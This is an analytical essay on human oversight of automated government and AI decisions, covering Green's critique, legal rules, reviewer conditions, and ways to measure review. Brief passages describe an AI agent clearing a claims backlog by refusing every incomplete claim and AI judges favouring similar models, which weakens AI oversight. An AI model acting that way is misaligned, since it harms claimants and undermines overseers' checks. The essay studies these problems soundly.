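Green (2022) makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 documents on such oversight, including laws, bills, official guidance and the manuals for two controversial risk-scoring tools, and found three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
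|---|---:|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A token human can be enough to avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human makes the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody defines "meaningful", and the usual ingredients don't reliably help |

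His argument runs as follows:

1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can recognise bad outputs and correct them.
3. Most of the research suggests that overseers can't do this reliably.
4. So the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.

Green cites evidence from real use as well as experiments on reviewers. Police in London thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

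The third premise is the most open to challenge. Green acknowledges that child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania overrode many of their tool's errors. Overrides that add mistakes can also be worthwhile if they prevent the most expensive ones, as in the housing-benefit example. The research seems to show that nobody should assume a reviewer is effective, but not that reviewers never are.

Green is more convincing in criticizing policies that treat frequent overrides as a sign of good oversight. Under some European and British guidance, an algorithm's decisions should count as automated if people agree with it too often. Suppose a regulator expected the agency's reviewers to overturn 10% of decisions to prove their independence. The model gets 200 of its 10,000 monthly decisions wrong, so even reviewers who spotted every mistake would have to overturn 800 correct decisions to reach the target.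 Green says that if an algorithm needs that many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

He finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness but let judges consult it as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But judges have no reason to consult a score that must never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court's doubts about the program still matter.

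### Making the institution justify itself

Green doesn't want to remove the human and leave the algorithm to run by itself. He proposes that an agency should have to justify a system before adopting it:

1. The agency rules out uses that would be unjust however accurate the algorithm was. Green puts police facial recognition in this group.
2. It assesses how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.
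3. If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency tests whether they can, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. It also plans how to monitor them afterwards.
4. It publishes all this and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already makes city departments get the City Council's approval for surveillance technology.

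Adding up a housing-benefit claimant's payslips takes very little discretion, so under Green's scheme a well-tested program could do most of it. Deciding whether a claimant and a partner who stays four nights a week count as a couple takes a lot of discretion, so people would make that decision without the program unless research showed that it helped them.

This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, who have far more control over it than the clerk who reviews its outputs. But a written justification can become a formality too. The Robodebt proposal that went to the Australian Cabinet left out averaging, the method that made the debts unlawful. Publication is probably the most important step, because a tenants' adviser who read the proposal could have asked how the government planned to work out fortnightly income.

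### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, a human reviewer can take the blame as the person closest to the automated system, which protects the system and the people who built or bought it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers were partly to blame, because they should have looked for other evidence before arresting anyone, but they hadn't chosen to give the police such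 an unreliable tool.

A harder case is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver had working brakes and a view of the road, so she was more than a scapegoat. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter the inattention that sets in when a car usually drives itself.

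*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the general pattern as giving responsibility to whoever is closest instead of whoever has control. If a programmer is answerable for an AI agent's changes but can't halt them, the company should either give her a way to halt them or make someone who can halt them responsible. People in this position may also feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants overseeing a drone in an experiment felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash when they had no meaningful choice.

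Some organisations benefit from being vague about what the reviewer can do. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing and point out that the law can encourage it. The EU's draft AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to say a human was involved without giving details. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whether the human is there to train the system or to check its decisions, how the person affects those decisions, and what evidence shows this. The paper doesn't measure how many organisations would fail to answer these questions.

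### Four conditions for a reviewer

To say when a reviewer is more than a signature, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can reliably do that only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that isn't connected to anything is a "pseudo-option".
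- **Epistemic access.** The reviewer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The reviewer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** The reviewer wants to reduce the risk, and gives suitable weight to the interests of everyone affected.

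On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and a person who meets all four is also effective. For example, a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately marks down Black applicants is fully responsible for what he does, but his oversight is not effective. A moral crumple zone is unfair, on the same account, because the person who takes the blame lacks at least one of the conditions for being responsible.

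The four conditions are more useful for working out why a reviewer keeps missing errors than for measuring how many the reviewer catches. Each condition has to hold to a "sufficient" or "fitting" degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave that degree open because a factory robot and an admissions program need different things. An organisation can't use the conditions to prove that its reviewers catch enough, and a reviewer who seems to meet all four may still miss a large share of errors.

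### Three minutes per claim

Suppose a clerk at the housing-benefit agency has three minutes to review each decision the model makes. In a seven-hour day she reviews 140 decisions, about three of which are wrong.

Her biggest problem is epistemic access, or knowing enough about the case to judge the decision. A typical file might contain an application form, a tenancy agreement, three payslips and a bank statement. Spending half a minute on each document would take all three minutes and leave no time to compare them. She will probably read the model's summary instead and so approve the decision without validating it. If the model has misread a payslip, the summary is likely to repeat the mistake.

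She seems to have causal power, since she can click "overturn" and change the decision. Suppose every override requires a written report that takes ten minutes. If she overturns 5.7% of decisions, the average for the agency's reviewers, she will write eight reports a day and fall 27 claims behind. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are unattractive. Overriding is still a real option for her, so she still has causal power. She would lose it if a supervisor routinely reversed her overrides.

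The reports are more likely to affect her intentions. Having to justify her decisions can make her more careful, but it can also discourage her from overriding an output she believes is wrong. If the agency also pays a bonus for speed, it gives her a financial incentive to agree with the model. Her self-control will vary over the day, and the 140th file will probably get less attention than the first.

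Three minutes may still be enough. If her time costs $30 an hour, each review costs $1.50. With the agency's other figures unchanged, review would pay for itself if she caught just over 11% of the wrong decisions, and she might manage that by spotting errors obvious from the first page. But if she approves everything, the agency spends $15,000 a month and prevents no errors.

If a family is evicted because a reviewer had no time to open a payslip, most of the responsibility belongs to the manager who set the target. The reviewer is still responsible for mistakes she could see.

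### Control over the whole system

A different account of human control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions. They point out that a person can be in the loop without being in control, for example if their only job is to press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

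Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury should respond to the temperature and not the humidity. A benefits model fails to track if it refuses rural claims because two offices never digitised their files, since undigitised files are not a reason to refuse someone housing.

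Tracing means that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who designs or uses it, understands what it can do, and appreciates their own responsibility for it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, uses the Uber crash to explain that the company couldn't have met this condition by arbitrarily declaring the safety driver responsible. She would have needed the right training, the physical and mental ability to do the job, and a car that allowed her to act in time.

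Tracking concerns the system, whereas the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues describe the reviewer. An insulin pump could meet both tracking and tracing with nobody approving its doses, if it responds to the patient's needs and a doctor who understands the pump has set its limits. A clerk could meet all four conditions while checking a model that tracks the wrong things. The four conditions are therefore more useful for judging a review job, and tracking for deciding whether to adopt the system, which Green wants agencies to decide first.

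Tracking is harder when people's reasons differ or compete. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an AI agent can track someone's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to track their more distant ones. For example, a manager who wants families to get their money sooner might tell an agent to clear a backlog of claims, and the agent could do so by refusing every incomplete one. Kozlovski adds that the relevant reasons don't always favour a single option. If a disabled man and a family with a baby both need the last emergency flat, there may be no single correct choice for the system to track.

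### Who else is watching

A clerk who reviews one file at a time can't see that the model refuses twice as many rural claims as urban ones. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. At the housing-benefit agency they might look like this:

| Layer | Who does it | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The clerk | This claimant's decision |
| Systemic | Developers who study results over many claims | The model, or the way clerks use it |
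| Compliance | An officer who enforces legal and contractual duties | Whether the agency must retrain the model |

Information has to move between the layers. When Australian tribunals rejected Robodebt's averaged debts, for example, the correction never reached the systemic layer.

Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones unchanged well enough that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

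The agency's reviewers do some error detection. They add mistakes overall but reduce the money lost, so whether they achieve synergy depends on the measure. An agency that claims synergy should say what it is measuring. The framework came out of discussions at a 2025 research seminar. It offers a way to organise oversight but no evidence that organisations with three layers do less harm.

### What the law asks of reviewers

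Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based "solely" on automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Read literally, the article would not cover any claim the clerk signs. European data protection authorities closed part of this gap in 2018 with guidance that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A clerk who has no time to open the payslips probably doesn't meet that standard.

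In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have been left without an explanation of her score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender could not have explained the score.

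This is the strongest legal answer to nominal oversight so far, because it depends on how much the machine influenced the decision, not on whether a person was present. But "draws strongly" is hard to apply to a good model. A clerk who agrees with an accurate model 98% of the time may be deferring to it, or checking carefully and finding few errors. The ruling also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is less certain how it applies to an agency's own model. And it gives more people the rights that come with automated decisions without improving anyone's review. One of these is the right to ask for human intervention, which Green criticises because it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed.

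The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the other side and regulates how developers and users of high-risk systems must set up oversight. Article 14 covers the system's design and Article 26 covers the organisation that uses it. Both can be compared with the four conditions:

| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 require |
|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can disregard, override or stop the system, and has the authority to do so |
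| Epistemic access | The reviewer can understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output, and has the necessary competence and training |
| Self-control | The design helps the reviewer stay aware of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | No direct requirement |

The match is fairly good on paper, but neither article sets a catch rate or a minimum time per case. The law also splits the duties. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues explain in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the developer has to determine suitable oversight measures, while the organisation that uses the system chooses the reviewers and has to give them the support they need. A developer can build an override button but can't stop an agency from setting a three-minute target. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, though the legal text doesn't mention it. Langer and colleagues write that it is still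 unsettled when oversight counts as sufficiently effective, and they hope technical standards will help.

The agency might argue that its model is exempt from these duties because it only does preparatory work for the clerk. This would probably fail, because the Act's exemption for some preparatory systems does not cover those that profile people, and estimating someone's income and eligibility looks very much like profiling.

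None of these duties binds the agency yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 to systems that decide on public benefits, but an amending law delayed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the new dates are December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

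Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection rules took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This is a better test than whether any human took part. However, the Act does little to define meaningful involvement beyond requiring people to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, though the government can add detail by regulation. The Act also allows significant automated decisions more freely than before, except where they use sensitive data such as health records, but organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

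Under the British rule, the clerk's claimants have all these rights only if her review is a formality. An agency therefore has a reason to describe her review as meaningful, and a claimant who sees only a signed letter has little chance of showing otherwise.

### Can an organisation save time and still review?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, argue that for general-purpose AI the problem is deeper than bad management. With a narrow tool, such as one that scores how likely two photographs are to show the same person, the officer doesn't repeat the tool's work. She adds what she knows about the case and decides whether the match makes sense. A general-purpose model does the analysis itself, for example by summarising a long file of witness statements. Their argument then goes like this:

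1. To find an error in the summary, the officer has to know the correct analysis already or work it out herself.
2. If she already knows it, she doesn't need the summary.
3. If she has to work it out, she repeats the work that the model was supposed to save her.
4. So a police force can have the time saving or meaningful review, but not both.

The first premise is too strong, because checking an answer can be much quicker than producing it. An officer might need an hour to find the one phone number that appears in three separate case files, but a minute to confirm it once a model has told her where to look. A translator can usually correct a decent draft faster than she could write one. More generally, if an officer needs P minutes to do a task herself and V minutes to check the model's version, and has to redo a share r of the tasks from scratch, the model saves time whenever:

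V + r·P < P

If a report takes 60 minutes to write and 15 to check, and one report in ten needs rewriting, the officer spends an average of 21 minutes instead of 60. Relins and Birks are right only about tasks where checking the output takes nearly as long as producing it, or where the output needs redoing very often. They limit their claim to "many of the tasks" that people propose for these models, which makes it more plausible but means that somebody has to examine each task.

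Checks that take little effort can also be unreliable. Relins and Birks cite research in which AI-written code that passed automatic tests was often still unfit for use. Some of FrontierMath's expert reviewers also seem to have accepted wrong answers. The officer's 15-minute check counts as review only if the officer catches a reasonable share of the errors.

The contrast with narrow tools also seems overstated. Most of Green's evidence concerns narrow tools, including facial recognition and risk scores, and people were often poor at overseeing those. Relins and Birks recommend pausing operational police use of general-purpose models until there is good evidence for specific tasks. A pause is easier to defend for summaries that affect an arrest than for a translated appointment letter, although they rightly point out that a low-stakes document can become a high-stakes one. For example, a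 supervisor may later rely on a routine incident summary to decide whether a child is in danger.

Their argument is strongest for omissions. Suppose a model condenses 200 pages of statements into 12 findings, each with a page reference. At two minutes each, an officer can check all the references in 24 minutes, and she may well catch a misquoted time or a wrong name. But if one witness mentioned a second car and the summary leaves it out, no reference leads to that page. To find it, she would have to read the statements, which would take more than six and a half hours at two minutes a page.

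## How to design review and measure whether it works

An officer who has to find an omission in a 200-page file doesn't know what is missing or where it would be. A well-designed review spares her most of that search, because she knows which mistakes are likely, sees the cases where they do the most damage, and has something to compare the output with. The organisation also has to test whether she finds the mistakes, and limit the damage when she misses them.

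### Name the error first

Specific questions guide reviewers better than an instruction to "check the decision." The housing-benefit agency could use complaints and past corrections to list the mistakes its model has made, then give reviewers a question about each, such as whether a payslip is weekly or monthly. Some evidence for this comes from the 36 programmers who checked a coding agent's work. Nearly all their repairs of silent defects followed a check aimed at a specific requirement.

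A list is quick to write, but reviewers may stop looking for anything that isn't on it. So the agency should end the list with an open question and add every new kind of error anyone finds.

The company also has to decide how much damage the system could do. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, recommends judging this by what an agent could reach with its tools and passwords if a control failed, as well as by what it normally does. The framework treats human review as a control that the company has to test, so the company can't rate a system as low-risk just because a person looks at its output. The framework draws on published guidance and interviews with 18 experts, but nobody has yet shown that companies that use it have fewer accidents.

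### What four reviewers can do

A proper review of a benefit claim means opening the documents, working out the income and perhaps phoning a landlord. If this takes 20 minutes, reviewing all 10,000 of the month's decisions would take 3,333 hours. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for this work, the agency would need 28 reviewers.

The four reviewers have 480 hours in total. They can spend just under three minutes on each claim if they check every one, or 20 minutes each on 1,440 claims.

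The better choice depends on how many errors each kind of review catches and whether the agency can tell which claims are risky. Suppose a three-minute check catches 15% of errors and a 20-minute review catches 80%. Suppose also that the riskiest 1,040 claims contain 120 of the month's 200 errors, and the next 400 contain another 15.

| Use of the 480 hours | Errors among the claims reviewed | Errors caught |
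|---|---:|---:|
| Three minutes on all 10,000 claims | 200 | 30 |
| 20 minutes on 1,440 random claims | 29 | 23 |
| 20 minutes on the 1,440 riskiest claims | 135 | 108 |
| 20 minutes on the 1,040 riskiest and 400 random claims | 124 | 99 |

These figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on how well the agency ranks claims. If its ranking were no better than chance, its reviewers would catch more errors by skimming every claim.

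The ranking should reflect both the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do. If 600 of the model's decisions each month would stop an existing payment, all 600 belong in the high-risk group, because a family could lose its home if one is wrong. The other 440 places can go to claims with low confidence scores, claims from the rural offices and claims where a second model gives a different answer. A trained deferral rule could also choose them.

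A high-risk group like this also makes the reviewers' job easier. About one decision in nine is wrong, compared with one in 50 among all claims, so reviewers have more reason to keep looking. Even if a reviewer's catch rate stayed at 40% and her false alarm rate at 5%, about half of her objections would be right, up from 14%.

The 400 random claims come from the 8,960 that nobody would otherwise look at. Reviewing 400 more high-risk claims instead would catch about nine more errors a month, and missing those errors harms families. But the random sample lets the agency discover errors that its ranking misses. Suppose employers adopt a new payslip format and the model misreads another 2% of the ordinary claims with high confidence. The high-risk group might look the same as before, but reviewers would find about nine errors in the random sample instead of the usual three.

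One month's sample gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers find three errors in 400 claims and miss a fifth of the errors, the true error rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.7%. The agency should pool several months before it draws more precise conclusions. It can also sample rural claims more heavily, as long as it gives each one less weight in the overall rate.

Hiring the other 24 reviewers would cost about $86,000 a month at $30 an hour, and the extra 61 corrections would prevent about $305,000 in losses. By its own cost rule, the agency should hire them unless they would also overturn many correct decisions. It may not want to, because most of the losses fall on claimants and don't appear in its budget. The rest of the design assumes the agency still has four reviewers.

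### Evidence from outside the model

A reviewer who sees only the model's summary can only check whether it sounds right. The agency could show reviewers the original documents before the summary, and get payroll records directly from employers or the tax authority. Such evidence seems to have helped Pennsylvania's child-welfare workers resist wrong risk scores.

Outside evidence is usually the most burdensome part of a review. The agency needs legal authority to obtain payroll records, claimants lose some privacy, and the records contain their own mistakes. If the model already used those records to make its decision, they are no longer independent evidence, and a phone call to the landlord may be more useful than another database.

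### Judging before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that can reduce anchoring by making people think before they can accept the machine's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first.

In an influential early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient.

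| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think helped when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall, forcing them to think made no significant difference. Judging from the averages, people did about five percentage points worse on the questions the AI got right, which cancelled out most of the gain. This could still be worthwhile for the benefits agency, because an uncaught error costs it 25 times as much as a wrongly overturned decision.

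Participants handled the AI's mistakes best when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. An agency that chooses a review screen based on staff preference may therefore choose a bad one.

Experiments with professionals have had mixed results. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of animals. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw the flag immediately agreed with it 71% of the time, and those who had recorded their own diagnosis first agreed 65% of the time. Recording a diagnosis first took no measurable extra time, but it didn't make the radiologists more accurate. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Reviewers may be reluctant to change an answer they have already recorded, even when it is wrong.

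*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 doctors. Doctors scored 85% on diagnostic cases when the AI went first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, though doctors did better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. Among those who followed the instructions, answering first took about a minute and a half longer per case.

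These doctors did revise their answers after seeing the AI's opinion, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and fell in 12. They may have revised because the AI wrote out where it agreed and disagreed with them, while the radiologists saw only flags and confidence scores.

Other designs prompt people to question the AI's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five AI-assisted writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One prompt asked people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and another asked what would happen if a step changed. People accepted fewer faulty outputs with the assumptions prompt than with the "what if" prompt. But neither prompt was significantly better than no prompt, and one of the paper's adjusted analyses links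 the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback. These results only weakly support the abstract's claim that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance.

The evidence favours asking for a first judgement in a few places where anchoring is likely and the reviewer can work out the answer from the documents. At the benefits agency, these might be the claimant's monthly income and who lives in the home. The reviewer could also record how confident she is. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident and 36% when most confident. Deferring more when less confident is sensible if confidence tracks accuracy, and the agency can check whether its reviewers' confidence does.

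### Time, authority and independence

The agency should give its most difficult claims to its most experienced caseworkers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. But the study had only nine readers, and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment were often misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the first ten AI suggestions in that experiment were always right, to establish the system's credibility. Experts may be harder to mislead before they come to trust a system.

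A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each claim and has 120 hours a month can handle 360 claims, or about 18 a working day. Breaks and changes of task should help reviewers stay attentive, but nobody knows the ideal length of a session. The European Union lets airport staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but little is known about how their performance changes over that time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

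Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. Overturning a decision should take no more paperwork than approving it, so the agency could ask for one sentence of reasons either way. A reviewer who finds the same fault in three claims should also be able to pause all similar decisions until somebody investigates. Pauses will sometimes be mistaken, and families will wait longer for their money. But Robodebt is a strong argument for accepting these delays, because correcting debts one at a time did not stop the faulty method.

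The manager whose bonus depends on clearing claims should not be able to lift a pause. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody should oversee an output if they benefit from its approval. Better evidence for this comes from a field experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to independence alone.

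A separate review team has costs too. It needs its own manager, and may know less about how caseworkers handle claims in practice.

### Learning from corrections

When a reviewer overturns a decision, the agency should record the cause and later tell her whether an independent check agreed with her. This kind of feedback seems to have helped the 36 programmers catch more silent defects. The agency should also send the list of causes each week to someone with the authority to change the model.

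A model trained only on claims from the high-risk group could flag too many claims overall, because errors are much more common in that group than elsewhere. When the agency uses corrections as training data, it should combine the high-risk claims with the random sample, weight each claim suitably, and include only corrections that someone has confirmed from the documents. An approval by itself is weak evidence that a decision was right.

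### AI as a first filter

A second model can read all 10,000 claims for much less than human reviewers would cost. If each model makes mistakes on 2% of claims, they can disagree on at most 400 a month, which would fit within the 440 places for other high-risk claims.

Agreement between the models is harder to interpret. Most of these decisions are yes or no, so the models usually agree when both are wrong. If the second model's mistakes were independent of the first's, it would repeat only about four of the first model's 200 errors. But if the same claims are difficult for both, and the second model has a 50% chance of getting each of those 200 wrong, it would repeat about 100.

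Language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so using another company's model as the checker may help less than hoped.

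*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues, found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved.

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro provides less direct evidence. The engineers cited lenient tests, which accept bad fixes, as the main fault more than twice as often as the AI agents did. This suggests that the agents had a common blind spot, but the audit didn't measure whether the models being tested had it too.

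The agency can make the checker more independent by giving it different evidence and withholding the first model's answer. Telling the checker to ignore that answer may not be enough. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's opinion, but the transcripts suggested the opinion influenced the system anyway.

A checker is therefore useful for adding claims to the human review queue, but its approval is a poor reason to remove a claim from the random sample. The agency should also test the checker on known errors, particularly those the first model made with high confidence.

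### Planting errors, as airports do

Airports have long used seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted among real cases, in a system called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report it, the software shows that the threat was artificial, and she examines the bag again without it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) explains that screeners would otherwise get very little feedback because real threats are so rare.

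*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this method. It covers 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to find real prohibited items that undercover testers carried through the checkpoint, so the scores are useful.

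But screeners found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the planted images. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may have got used to seeing the same ones, so the airport couldn't tell whether scores rose because of better screening or familiarity. As most screeners approached a perfect score, distinguishing better screeners from worse ones also became harder. In the first six months, each screener had to see 93 images for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. In the last six months, each had to see 189.

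The benefits agency could copy old claims whose correct answers it knows, change the names, and add a mistake such as a weekly payslip recorded as monthly. Its software would have to remove these claims before anybody received a letter or a payment. To estimate a catch rate d to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the agency needs roughly this many:

n = 1.96² × d × (1 − d) / m²

For a catch rate of 40% and a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the number of planted claims needed is n = 3.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.01, or about 93. Reviewing them takes 31 hours. Over three months, that is about 31 claims and ten hours a month.

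The result applies to the whole team. Each of the four reviewers would see only about 23 planted claims in three months, so an individual's score would have a margin of error of 20 points, which is far too imprecise for deciding anyone's pay. The European Union requires extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Buser and colleagues say that scores with consequences for individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images per screener to reach.

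Planting errors in claims shows only whether reviewers catch the kinds of errors the agency thought to plant. A manager who wants a good result can plant easy ones, and reviewers who recognize the names on planted claims can warn each other. An independent team should choose the errors, base them on mistakes found in real claims, and replace them regularly. The team could also submit a few fictional claims through the usual application form, much as airports send testers through security checkpoints.

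A higher catch rate can also mean that reviewers have simply started to object more often. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates the two with measures from signal detection theory. If H is the catch rate, F is the false alarm rate and Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, then:

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well a reviewer tells right decisions from wrong ones, and the criterion measures how much evidence she wants before she objects. Suppose her catch rate rises from 40% to 60% while her false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 13%. Her sensitivity is still 1.39, so the only change is that she objects on less evidence. To measure both rates, the agency has to include claims it knows are correct as well as claims with planted errors. The airport had no images known to be safe to go with its planted ones, so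 Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate false alarm rates.

### Other ways to measure review

In a blind second review, another reviewer judges the same claims without knowing the first reviewer's verdicts. Comparing the two sets of results gives an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 15 real errors in a set of claims, the second finds 12, and 10 of those errors appear in both sets. If the reviewers work independently, the estimated total is 15 × 12 / 10 = 18. Together they found 17, so they probably missed one.

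This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for anyone to find, because both reviewers miss them. It also fails if the reviewers talk to each other. Reviewing 69 items a second time each month takes 23 hours.

An override rate is very easy to collect but not very informative by itself. A reviewer who overturns exactly the 2% of decisions that are wrong has the same rate as one who overturns 2% at random. If reviewers record their own answer first, the agency can calculate two more useful figures, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses to study advice from several AI systems. The first is how often reviewers switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they were wrong. The second is how often they keep their own right answer when the AI is wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and zero on the second. Reviewers can still game these figures by recording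 a careless first answer, or by checking the model's answer in another window before recording their own.

Very short review times are a warning sign, especially if they fall while approval rates stay the same. Long review times are weaker evidence of care, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is harder to fake but closer to surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers may reuse such data to judge staff, and that people will work towards whatever figure is measured.

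Comparisons of review times can also mislead when reviewers choose which cases to review with AI. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), some radiologists used the AI-supported software for scans it had already tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. A simple comparison would have made reading with AI look faster partly because those scans were easier.

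Later outcomes, such as appeals and evictions, are closest to what the agency cares about, but they can take months to appear, and wrongly paid claimants seldom complain. An agency can also reduce appeals by making them harder to file. Outcomes are most useful alongside the random sample, which doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

### Protection when review fails

Even a reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses one in five, so the agency needs ways to limit the harm.

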